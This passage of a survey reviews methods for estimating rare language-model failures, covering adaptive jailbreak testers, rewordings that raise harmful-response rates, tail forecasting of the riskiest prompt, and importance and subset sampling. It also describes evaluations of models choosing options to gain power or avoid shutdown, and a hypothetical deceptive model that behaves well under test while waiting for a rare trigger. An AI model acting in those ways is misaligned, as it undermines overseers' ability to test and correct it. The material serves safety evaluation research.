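A much larger study, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), examined wrong answers instead of harmful ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models that had first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges to their answer. They conclude that the risk of a first wrong answer accelerates over the conversation. If some questions were harder than others but the risk on each stayed constant, the average risk would fall. So if the conclusion is right, the challenges must have changed the risk within individual conversations.

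Li and colleagues also found that a sudden change of topic between consecutive prompts greatly increased the hazard, while a large total change seemed to reduce it. The second finding is doubtful, since a conversation has to last a while to accumulate much change. When they used their risk model to raise alarms in 140 new conversations, it gave a warning before the error in 76% of those that failed and a false alarm in 19% of the others.

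*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures how long an automated tester that adapts to each reply takes to get a model to help with a harmful task. The tester tries up to ten plans per request, each with up to ten turns, and stops when one succeeds. The summary score is the sum of the shares of requests on which the tester has succeeded within one plan, within two plans, and so on up to ten. If the tester succeeds on half of the requests with the first plan and never succeeds on the rest, the score is 5. If it succeeds on the same half only with the tenth plan, the score is 0.5, even though the final success rate is 50% in both cases.

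The adaptive test changed some models' rankings. A score from 0 to 100 measured how much of each harmful task the model carried out.

| | Single prompt | Up to ten adaptive plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash did worst on single prompts but ranked in the middle under the adaptive test. In the adaptive test, the tester could both adapt and make more attempts, and the score counts only its best plan for each request. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from adapting.

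Talokar and colleagues also compared languages, using a model that gives each request its own baseline hazard so that a difficult set of requests isn't mistaken for a difficult language. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% confidence interval), while for Gemini 3 Flash the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of the six languages.

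## Forecasting the riskiest prompt, 2025 to 2026

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts before release has probably not tried the riskiest of the next million prompts. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using the riskiest prompts in the test to forecast how risky that prompt will be.

The forecast uses each tested prompt's failure probability instead of a pass-or-fail result, because the probability shows how close the model is to failing even on a prompt that would almost certainly pass a single trial.

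### Three measures of deployment risk

Anthropic defines three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of these probabilities.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, which is the survival function at τ.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

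Two hypothetical deployments show how these can differ:

| | 1,000 queries, one at 30% and the rest at 0.01% | 100,000 queries, all at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 30% | 0.01% |
| Behavior frequency, τ = 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 37% | 99.995% |

In the second deployment, no single query is risky, but at least one harmful response is nearly certain. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its experiments.

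If queries are drawn independently from the input distribution, the average aggregate risk depends only on the mean failure probability, as it does for an attacker who picks a new request for every attempt. The riskiest prompts still matter because they can account for much of the mean and a small test can miss them.

### How the highest value grows

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is roughly a central limit theorem for maxima. If the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum of *n* independent values converges as *n* grows, the limit must be one of three types. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, distinguishes these types by the tail index, ξ, which equals 1/α for a power-law tail with exponent α.

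| Tail | Type | ξ | Effect of ten times as many draws on the typical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Fréchet | Positive | Multiplies it by a fixed factor |
| Exponential | Gumbel | Zero | Adds a fixed amount |
| Hard upper limit | Weibull | Negative | Closes a fixed share of the gap to the limit |

The exponential case is easy to work out. If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that all *n* of them are at most *x* is (1 − e^(−*x*))ⁿ. Setting *x* = ln *n* + *z* gives

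(1 − e^(−*z*)/*n*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−e^(−*z*))

The right-hand side is the Gumbel distribution. It doesn't depend on *n*, so a larger sample moves the distribution of the maximum to the right by ln *n* without changing its shape. Ten times as many draws add ln 10, or about 2.3, to the typical maximum.

### From ten scores to a forecast

A failure probability can't keep rising by a fixed amount, because it can't exceed 1. Anthropic therefore converts each probability into a score that has no upper or lower limit:

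ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The *Gumbel-tail method* assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, so the logarithm of their survival function is a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* < 0

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the failure probability of each of *m* test prompts and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is from its rank. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, counts as about one in 1,000.
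3. Fit the line to these ten points by least squares.
4. Find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt, the one whose risk only 1% of prompts reach, fails with probability one in a million, and the 1-in-1,000 prompt fails with probability one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A fixed rise in the score shrinks the exponent by a fixed proportion, here one-third for each tenfold step:

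| One prompt in | Exponent | Failure probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | forecast |

Sampling either measured prompt a few times would not worry a tester, but 100,000 queries are forecast to include a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts.

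Anthropic expects a Gumbel tail by analogy with language model training, where a model's prediction error on new text falls as a power of the computing used. Picking the worst of *n* prompts is also a kind of optimization, so the logarithm of the highest failure probability might follow a similar law.

Even if the scores belong to the Gumbel type, the line may not be straight over the range that matters. Normally distributed scores are of this type, but the logarithm of their survival function is curved. The 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values of a standard normal distribution are 2.33 and 3.09. A straight line through them predicts a 1-in-100,000 value of 4.62, but the actual value is 4.26.

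### Tests on models from 2024

For the main experiment, Anthropic had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The company tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. It made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

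The rival method fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln *p* for all the test prompts, so it relied mostly on typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mean error, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
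| Mean error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, but its mean error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average to produce that mean error. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the mean error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

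When Anthropic averaged the behavior frequency forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the Gumbel-tail error fell by half, to 0.38, but the lognormal error barely changed. This suggests that much of the Gumbel-tail error came from chance in the choice of evaluation prompts, while the lognormal method was wrong in the same direction nearly every time.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. But a model can phrase the same information in many other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) identifies relying on one sentence as a limitation and offers ways to estimate the probability of any harmful response with less compute.

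Anthropic did run a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used 10,000 queries, sampled 100 to 500 responses to each and checked them for a key term. The mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for simply assuming that the worst prompt in the evaluation would remain the worst. In cases where the highest failure probability passed 50% only in the deployment set, the forecast was above 50% three-quarters of the time. (A forecaster who always predicted more than 50% would have been right every time in these cases, so this figure means little without a rate of false alarms.)

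### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming budgets

A second experiment used ordinary instructions instead of hostile queries. Anthropic generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and combined them with 107 multiple-choice questions. Each question included an option for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The failure probability was the probability that the model picked that option.

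The forecasts of the worst system prompt's failure probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method. The advantage was much smaller when no system prompt in the evaluation had passed 50%, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, though forecasts are most useful when the evaluation hasn't already found a failure. When Anthropic combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. Anthropic cautions that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended use.

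The third experiment concerned red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better model that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. In 223 settings, Anthropic forecast which choice would find the riskier query and was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

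### Too few points in the tail

The line is based on ten prompts, so small errors in their scores can change the forecast a lot. In the example above, if the 1-in-1,000 prompt's failure probability were about three times higher, at 10^(−3.5), the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be 6.4%. If it were about three times lower, at 10^(−4.5), the forecast would be 0.3%.

The ten prompts also have to be extreme enough. They are the riskiest 1% of a 1,000-prompt test but the riskiest 10% of a 100-prompt test, and the curve may have a different slope further out.

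Ten scores are also too few to check that the tail is exponential. Zhou gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ from *k* tail values as about (1 + ξ)/√*k* for large *k*. For ten values from an exponential tail, this is roughly 0.32, too large to separate the three types reliably.

Zhou shows that a small sample can mislead. The estimated ξ, based on the most toxic 100 of 2,000 responses, was 0.69 for a small model and 0.97 for the same model with noise added to its inputs. A goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 responses each, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap about 30 times smaller. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 tail values per model.

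Those high values of ξ were an artifact of toxicity scores that can't exceed 1. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without that limit, the estimates for four models were between −0.18 and 0. Tails with these values are close to the Gumbel type, but if ξ is below zero, the tail is bounded and a straight line forecasts too high. The Gumbel-tail method avoids a noisy estimate of ξ by assuming that it is zero, but it is then hard to tell from the ten scores if that assumption is wrong.

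### A cause that the sample lacks

If one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual trigger that always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores come from other prompts, and the forecast for a million queries might still be 6.5%, although about ten of those queries would fail every time. Fitting another curve wouldn't help, because the sample contains no information about the trigger.

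*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into parts with different causes. One part is chance, which tends to make forecasts from ten points too high because the riskiest prompt in a test is on average rarer than its rank suggests. This may be one reason only 34% of Anthropic's forecasts were too low. Another part comes from curvature in the tail and can make forecasts too high or too low. Rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test always make forecasts too low.

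Close variants of a tested prompt can also be much riskier than the original. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would fail in about one in eight million responses to the original wording but in 28% of responses to the riskiest rewording.

They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest failure probability in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

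### Different prompts after release

The method assumes that test prompts and real queries come from the same input distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ greatly in how risky their 1-in-a-million prompts are, since replacing two prompts in a million is enough to change that risk.

A tester can adjust the forecast if they can put an upper bound on how much more common high-risk prompts are in real use than in the test. Suppose that, at every high level of risk, prompts above that level are at most ten times as common in real use. The tester can then make the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 6.5%. This adjustment accounts only for the change in prompts, so other sources of error remain.

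Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test such changes. It hopes that past queries will often resemble future ones, which would let developers draw test prompts from earlier use or a small trial release. But it concedes that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may use it in new ways. It also suggests tracking the highest failure probability after release and updating the forecast.

The tests also stopped at deployments about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. Anthropic argues that reaching that scale requires only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". The added distance on the plot is small, but each tenfold increase in queries can also bring in rarer kinds of prompt.

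Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset more than the model's own behavior. This wouldn't affect a forecast for the same mix, but a slope measured on one set of prompts may not apply to another. In the main misuse experiment, one AI model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instructions. Real users are more varied, so their queries probably include more kinds of rare prompts.

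### Eleven models on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true highest failure probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

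These results show that the method can fail badly on natural prompts, but the test was severe. The ten riskiest of the 44 prompts make up 23% of the set, which is a large share to treat as a tail, and the factors describe the worst deployment size for each model.

With more test prompts, the forecasts were often too high instead of too low. Another test used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast five scores, including response length and toxicity, for 50,000 prompts. On average, the forecasts were too high for four of the five. Schwarzer and Niekum think several of these scores level off near an upper limit that the forecast line overshoots. For the probability of an offensive first word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, each time for a deployment ten times as large. Developers therefore can't count on the method to overestimate risk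 rather than underestimate it.

Their own remedy is to change the model so that its behavior is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error when the test set is used to forecast the deployment set. In an artificial game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely.

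On the toxic prompts, the first training attempt produced models that replied mostly in asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it is most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

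## Estimating failure rates too small to count, 2024 to 2026

Forecasts of the riskiest prompt start from the failure probabilities of the tested prompts, and many of these are too small to measure by counting. A prompt that causes a failure once in a million responses has a 90% chance of causing none in 100,000. Since 2024, several groups have estimated such probabilities with methods that physicists and engineers use for rare events. Most of these methods make failures more common in a known way and then correct the estimate for that change.

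### A million years of testing

Engineers who had to show that aircraft software was safe faced this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every ten billion hours. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and ten copies running in parallel would take 114,000 years to produce a first failure.

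Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testers tend to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. It cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A program with 5,000 such bugs would fail about once a year, and fixing any one of them would barely change that rate.

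Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive very few inputs. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the test takes only 16 days. The limit therefore depends on how many inputs a tester can run compared with how many the system will receive in use. Language models are easy to run in parallel, but a popular one answers far more queries than any developer can afford to test.

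In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected that many readers had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had meant only that every kind of evidence has some limit. Faster computers had since made much longer tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. For language models, that program is the grader, whose false alarms can far outnumber such rare failures.

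### The cost of counting

When a tester samples *n* responses to a prompt with failure probability *p*, the standard error of the measured rate, as a share of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

Estimating a failure rate *p* with a 10% relative error takes about 100/*p* responses, enough to produce around 100 failures. That means a million responses to one prompt if *p* is one in 10,000, and 100 billion if *p* is one in a billion. A test that finds no failures needs fewer responses, but the rule of three then gives only an upper limit on *p*.

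Researchers looked for ways to estimate rare failures with less computation, in learned agents in 2018 and in image classifiers in 2019. Webb and colleagues' classifier study used a splitting method closely related to the subset simulation described below. This approach suits images better than text because a program can change an image by tiny amounts but must change text by at least part of a word.

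### The chance of a failure nobody has found

Searching for failures reveals little about the ones the search misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure without first finding an example.

Developers commonly use adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers train the model on them. Users may later try inputs that the red team never considered, or search harder than it did. The center proposes treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs. Even if this process almost never produces a catastrophic input, it has a definite probability of doing so, which developers could try to estimate and train the model to lower.

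The center is especially concerned about a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits for a real opportunity to cause harm, which it might recognize by some rare sign. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, though perhaps too rarely for any red team to see. Its failure probability would still be far higher than that of a harmless model, which would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. Even a rough estimate of this probability could therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

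This argument works only if the input distribution gives the trigger some probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could receive in use. But the trigger's probability can still be extremely small. A particular sequence of ten words, for example, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ if the tester draws ten words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

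No sample will contain such an input, so the estimate has to come from the model's internal workings. In an example from the center, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too high. If each measurement is too high for 1% of inputs and the measurements are independent, the chance that all 20 are too high is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the same inputs make all 20 too high, the chance is 1%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the measurements are independent, which is hard to check for combinations that nobody has observed.

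The method also needs a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions, and the center says it doesn't yet know how to build a reliable enough one. The center admits that its methods hadn't beaten importance sampling, which, unlike them, relies on finding examples.

### Predicting one token in a billion

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, tested both approaches on small models with one, two and four layers. They needed events that were rare but still common enough to check, so they estimated how often one particular token would be the one a model rated most likely to come next. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters.

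"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probability of each output token. It then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

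The first family of methods, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely, then weights each result to correct for the change. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can account for effects that depend on several tokens together.

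The second family, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary random inputs instead of searching for ones that produce the token, and records the internal activity just before the output. The main version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to get *n*² artificial records from *n* inputs. For example, 65,536 inputs could provide about 4.3 billion records. Some of these may produce the target token even if none of the real ones did. The estimate can still be wrong because the method treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

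Both versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The recombination method came third. A simpler kind of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the best score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

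Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second family, activation methods, because it can be easy to estimate the probability of an output even when finding an input that produces it is hopeless. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the hashes as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Activation methods might also allow a new kind of training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the failures found, whereas training with an activation method could lower the estimated probability of failures nobody has found.

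### What to do with an estimate of zero

To score an estimate *q* of a true probability *p*, Wu and Hilton used

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero, which importance sampling gives whenever it finds no example, scores infinity. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by fitting a curve that adjusts each method's estimates before scoring, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

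*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu ran the same methods on the same benchmark without adjusting the estimates, and importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens.

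They also tried a new method that moves step by step through the model's internal activity toward the region where the model outputs the target token. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method had the best score on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination scored better because it usually overestimates. A tester looking for catastrophic risks might prefer overestimates, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

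The true values in this benchmark are uncertain. An event with a one-in-a-billion probability should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The new method can also reach patterns of internal activity that no text would produce. Every model in the benchmark has at most four layers, so the results are weak evidence of how these methods would perform on the models people use.

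### Sampling from a riskier model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the more practical problem of estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They sampled responses from a *proposal*, a model more prone to harmful output than the original, and used the results to calculate the original model's probability of giving a harmful response.

For a prompt *x* and *k* responses from the proposal, the estimate is

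*p̂(x)* = (1/*k*) Σ *wᵢhᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is 1 if the grader counts response *i* as harmful and 0 otherwise. The weight *wᵢ* is the probability of that response under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If a response is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal, it appears 2,000 times too often, so it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 responses and the proposal fails 20% of the time. If every harmful response is exactly 2,000 times as likely under the proposal, 500 responses should contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then

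100 × (1/2,000)/500 = 0.0001

with a relative standard error of 9%. Ordinary sampling would need more than a million responses for the same precision, and 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of containing no failure at all.

Real proposals are less efficient because they make some harmful responses much more likely and others only slightly, so the weights vary. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the prompts to search automatically for the proposal that should give the most precise estimates. In their tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up in response to harmless but leading questions. The gain was greatest for the rarer behavior, flattery.

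The proposal can also miss one kind of failure. In the example above, suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The proposal produces the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does appear, its weight of 50 adds 50/500, or 0.1, to the estimate, making it about 1,000 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate is too low, and an evaluator cannot tell this from the sample.

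Angell and colleagues compared failure-rate estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per prompt with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses, and the two generally agreed. But they left out prompts with no failures in the ordinary responses, since these gave no value to compare. For the model Olmo-3-7B, that excluded about 82% of prompts. The weighted method also produced much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4, that are too small to check with 10,000 ordinary responses.

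### From 1.6% of prompts to 74%

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests, none of them worded to get around a model's safety training. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same response every time. Then they sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
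|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses rose from five to about 232. A greedy response is a poor guide to the probability of a harmful response because it shows only whether the most likely path leads to harm. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once each request was sampled 1,000 times.

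Grader errors accumulate over 10,000 responses, as they do over repeated attacks, but the grader seems to have rarely raised false alarms on Olmo's responses. For about 82% of the requests, it flagged none of the 10,000 responses, which would be very unlikely if its false alarm rate were above about two in 100,000. It may have made more mistakes on models with a different style.

A precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the failure rate of the same request in other words, as the rewordings tested on Llama-3.1-8B showed. For one request to Phi-4, the riskiest rewording raised the failure probability from five in a trillion to 0.15%. When Angell and colleagues sampled the riskiest rewordings in the ordinary way, harmful responses did appear sooner, so the differences weren't just errors in the weights.

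To forecast risk on unseen prompts, a tester can use the estimates for many prompts together. If *F*(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 0.1% of prompts exceed τ, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues used this formula to forecast the riskiest rewording. If no tested prompt exceeds τ, the observed share *F*(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero. To estimate the chance of exceeding such a τ, a tester still needs an extrapolation such as the Gumbel-tail method.

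The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and to conversations, where it would also need a simulated user.

### A children's story that is hard to read

Physicists often study rare events by exaggerating a measured property and then removing the exaggeration mathematically. In Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the property is a score φ for each response. The method samples from a distribution that multiplies the original probability of every response by

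e^(−λφ)

where λ is a setting that the tester chooses. If λ is −0.5, a response with a score of 14 becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to one with a score of 4. The tester collects samples at several values of λ and combines them, weighting each one to undo the change.

This method needs no second model, unlike that of Angell and colleagues. It cuts the current response at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that depends on λ and the change in the score. Repeating this many times produces responses with extreme scores.

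Dorman and colleagues tried this on a small model trained to write children's stories. They started every story with the same opening about a rhinoceros and estimated how often the continuation would score as very hard to read on a formula based on word and sentence length. Using about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the new method measured probability densities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach.

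Many of the rare stories in the samples were extremely repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave some of this text a high probability even though nothing similar was common in its training data. A tester could therefore watch for repeated tokens, which are easy to count, and stop such a response early.

The estimates are rough in the tails. When Dorman and colleagues compared results from half of the steps with results from all of them, some tail values differed by nearly 100%. The method also needs a score that changes gradually. A pass-or-fail safety grader doesn't show which harmless responses are closer to harmful ones, so a tester would need a score that rises as responses become more harmful.

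### Four steps of one in ten

*Subset simulation*, which the engineers Au and Beck introduced in 2001, also depends on a graded score. It breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second level, and so on, four steps lead to

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one prompt in 10,000. A tester can measure each of the four probabilities with a moderate sample.

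In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues applied this to language models with a method called RareTrap:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts, run the model on each and score the responses.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to create new ones, and reject any change that drops the score below the level. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
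4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target score.

If the method sets *m* − 1 levels before the final set of 1,000 prompts, and *r* of those prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1^(*m*−1) × *r*/1,000. The first set takes 1,000 runs of the model and each later set takes 900, so four sets take 3,700.

The scores were the length of the response, usually with a target of 20,000 tokens, and how repetitive it was, so neither measured harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort shows how the levels work. The longest tenth of its responses to the first 1,000 prompts reached 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the fourth set, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000, so the estimate is

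0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.0335%

A direct test with 3,700 prompts would produce only one such response on average. If the prompts at each level were independent, the relative standard error of the four-step estimate would be about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need around 100,000 prompts to match it. The actual error is larger because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

| Model | Target length in tokens | Estimated probability | Runs |
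|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 20,000 | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | 100% | 200 |

All of these models received prompts from the same distribution. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have received no text. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% of those in the fourth set. The estimates for Claude therefore describe the model and its filter together.

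Many of the failures among the ten open models weren't rare. In 16 of 40 tests, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts reached the target, so the method stopped there and reported an ordinary count. Eshra and colleagues compared subset simulation with ordinary sampling in four tests, with five runs each, and subset simulation's average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from ordinary sampling. They don't claim the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they checked.

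The method makes each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens, using a small language model's internal representation of tokens. This gives an exact distribution that other testers can reproduce, but the tokens don't have to form a sentence. Changing the small model can shift an estimate by a factor of up to about 100, so the figures are controlled comparisons. Eshra and colleagues warn that they are not failure rates for ordinary use.

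### How each method can miss a cluster

Subset simulation finds failures by working up from milder ones, so it can miss a failure that has no milder version nearby. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces an extremely long response, and similar prompts produce somewhat long ones. Another one in 2,000 prompts contains a trigger that also produces an extremely long response, but similar prompts without the trigger produce responses of ordinary length. The true probability of an extremely long response is 0.06%, but subset simulation could miss the triggered failures and estimate 0.01%.

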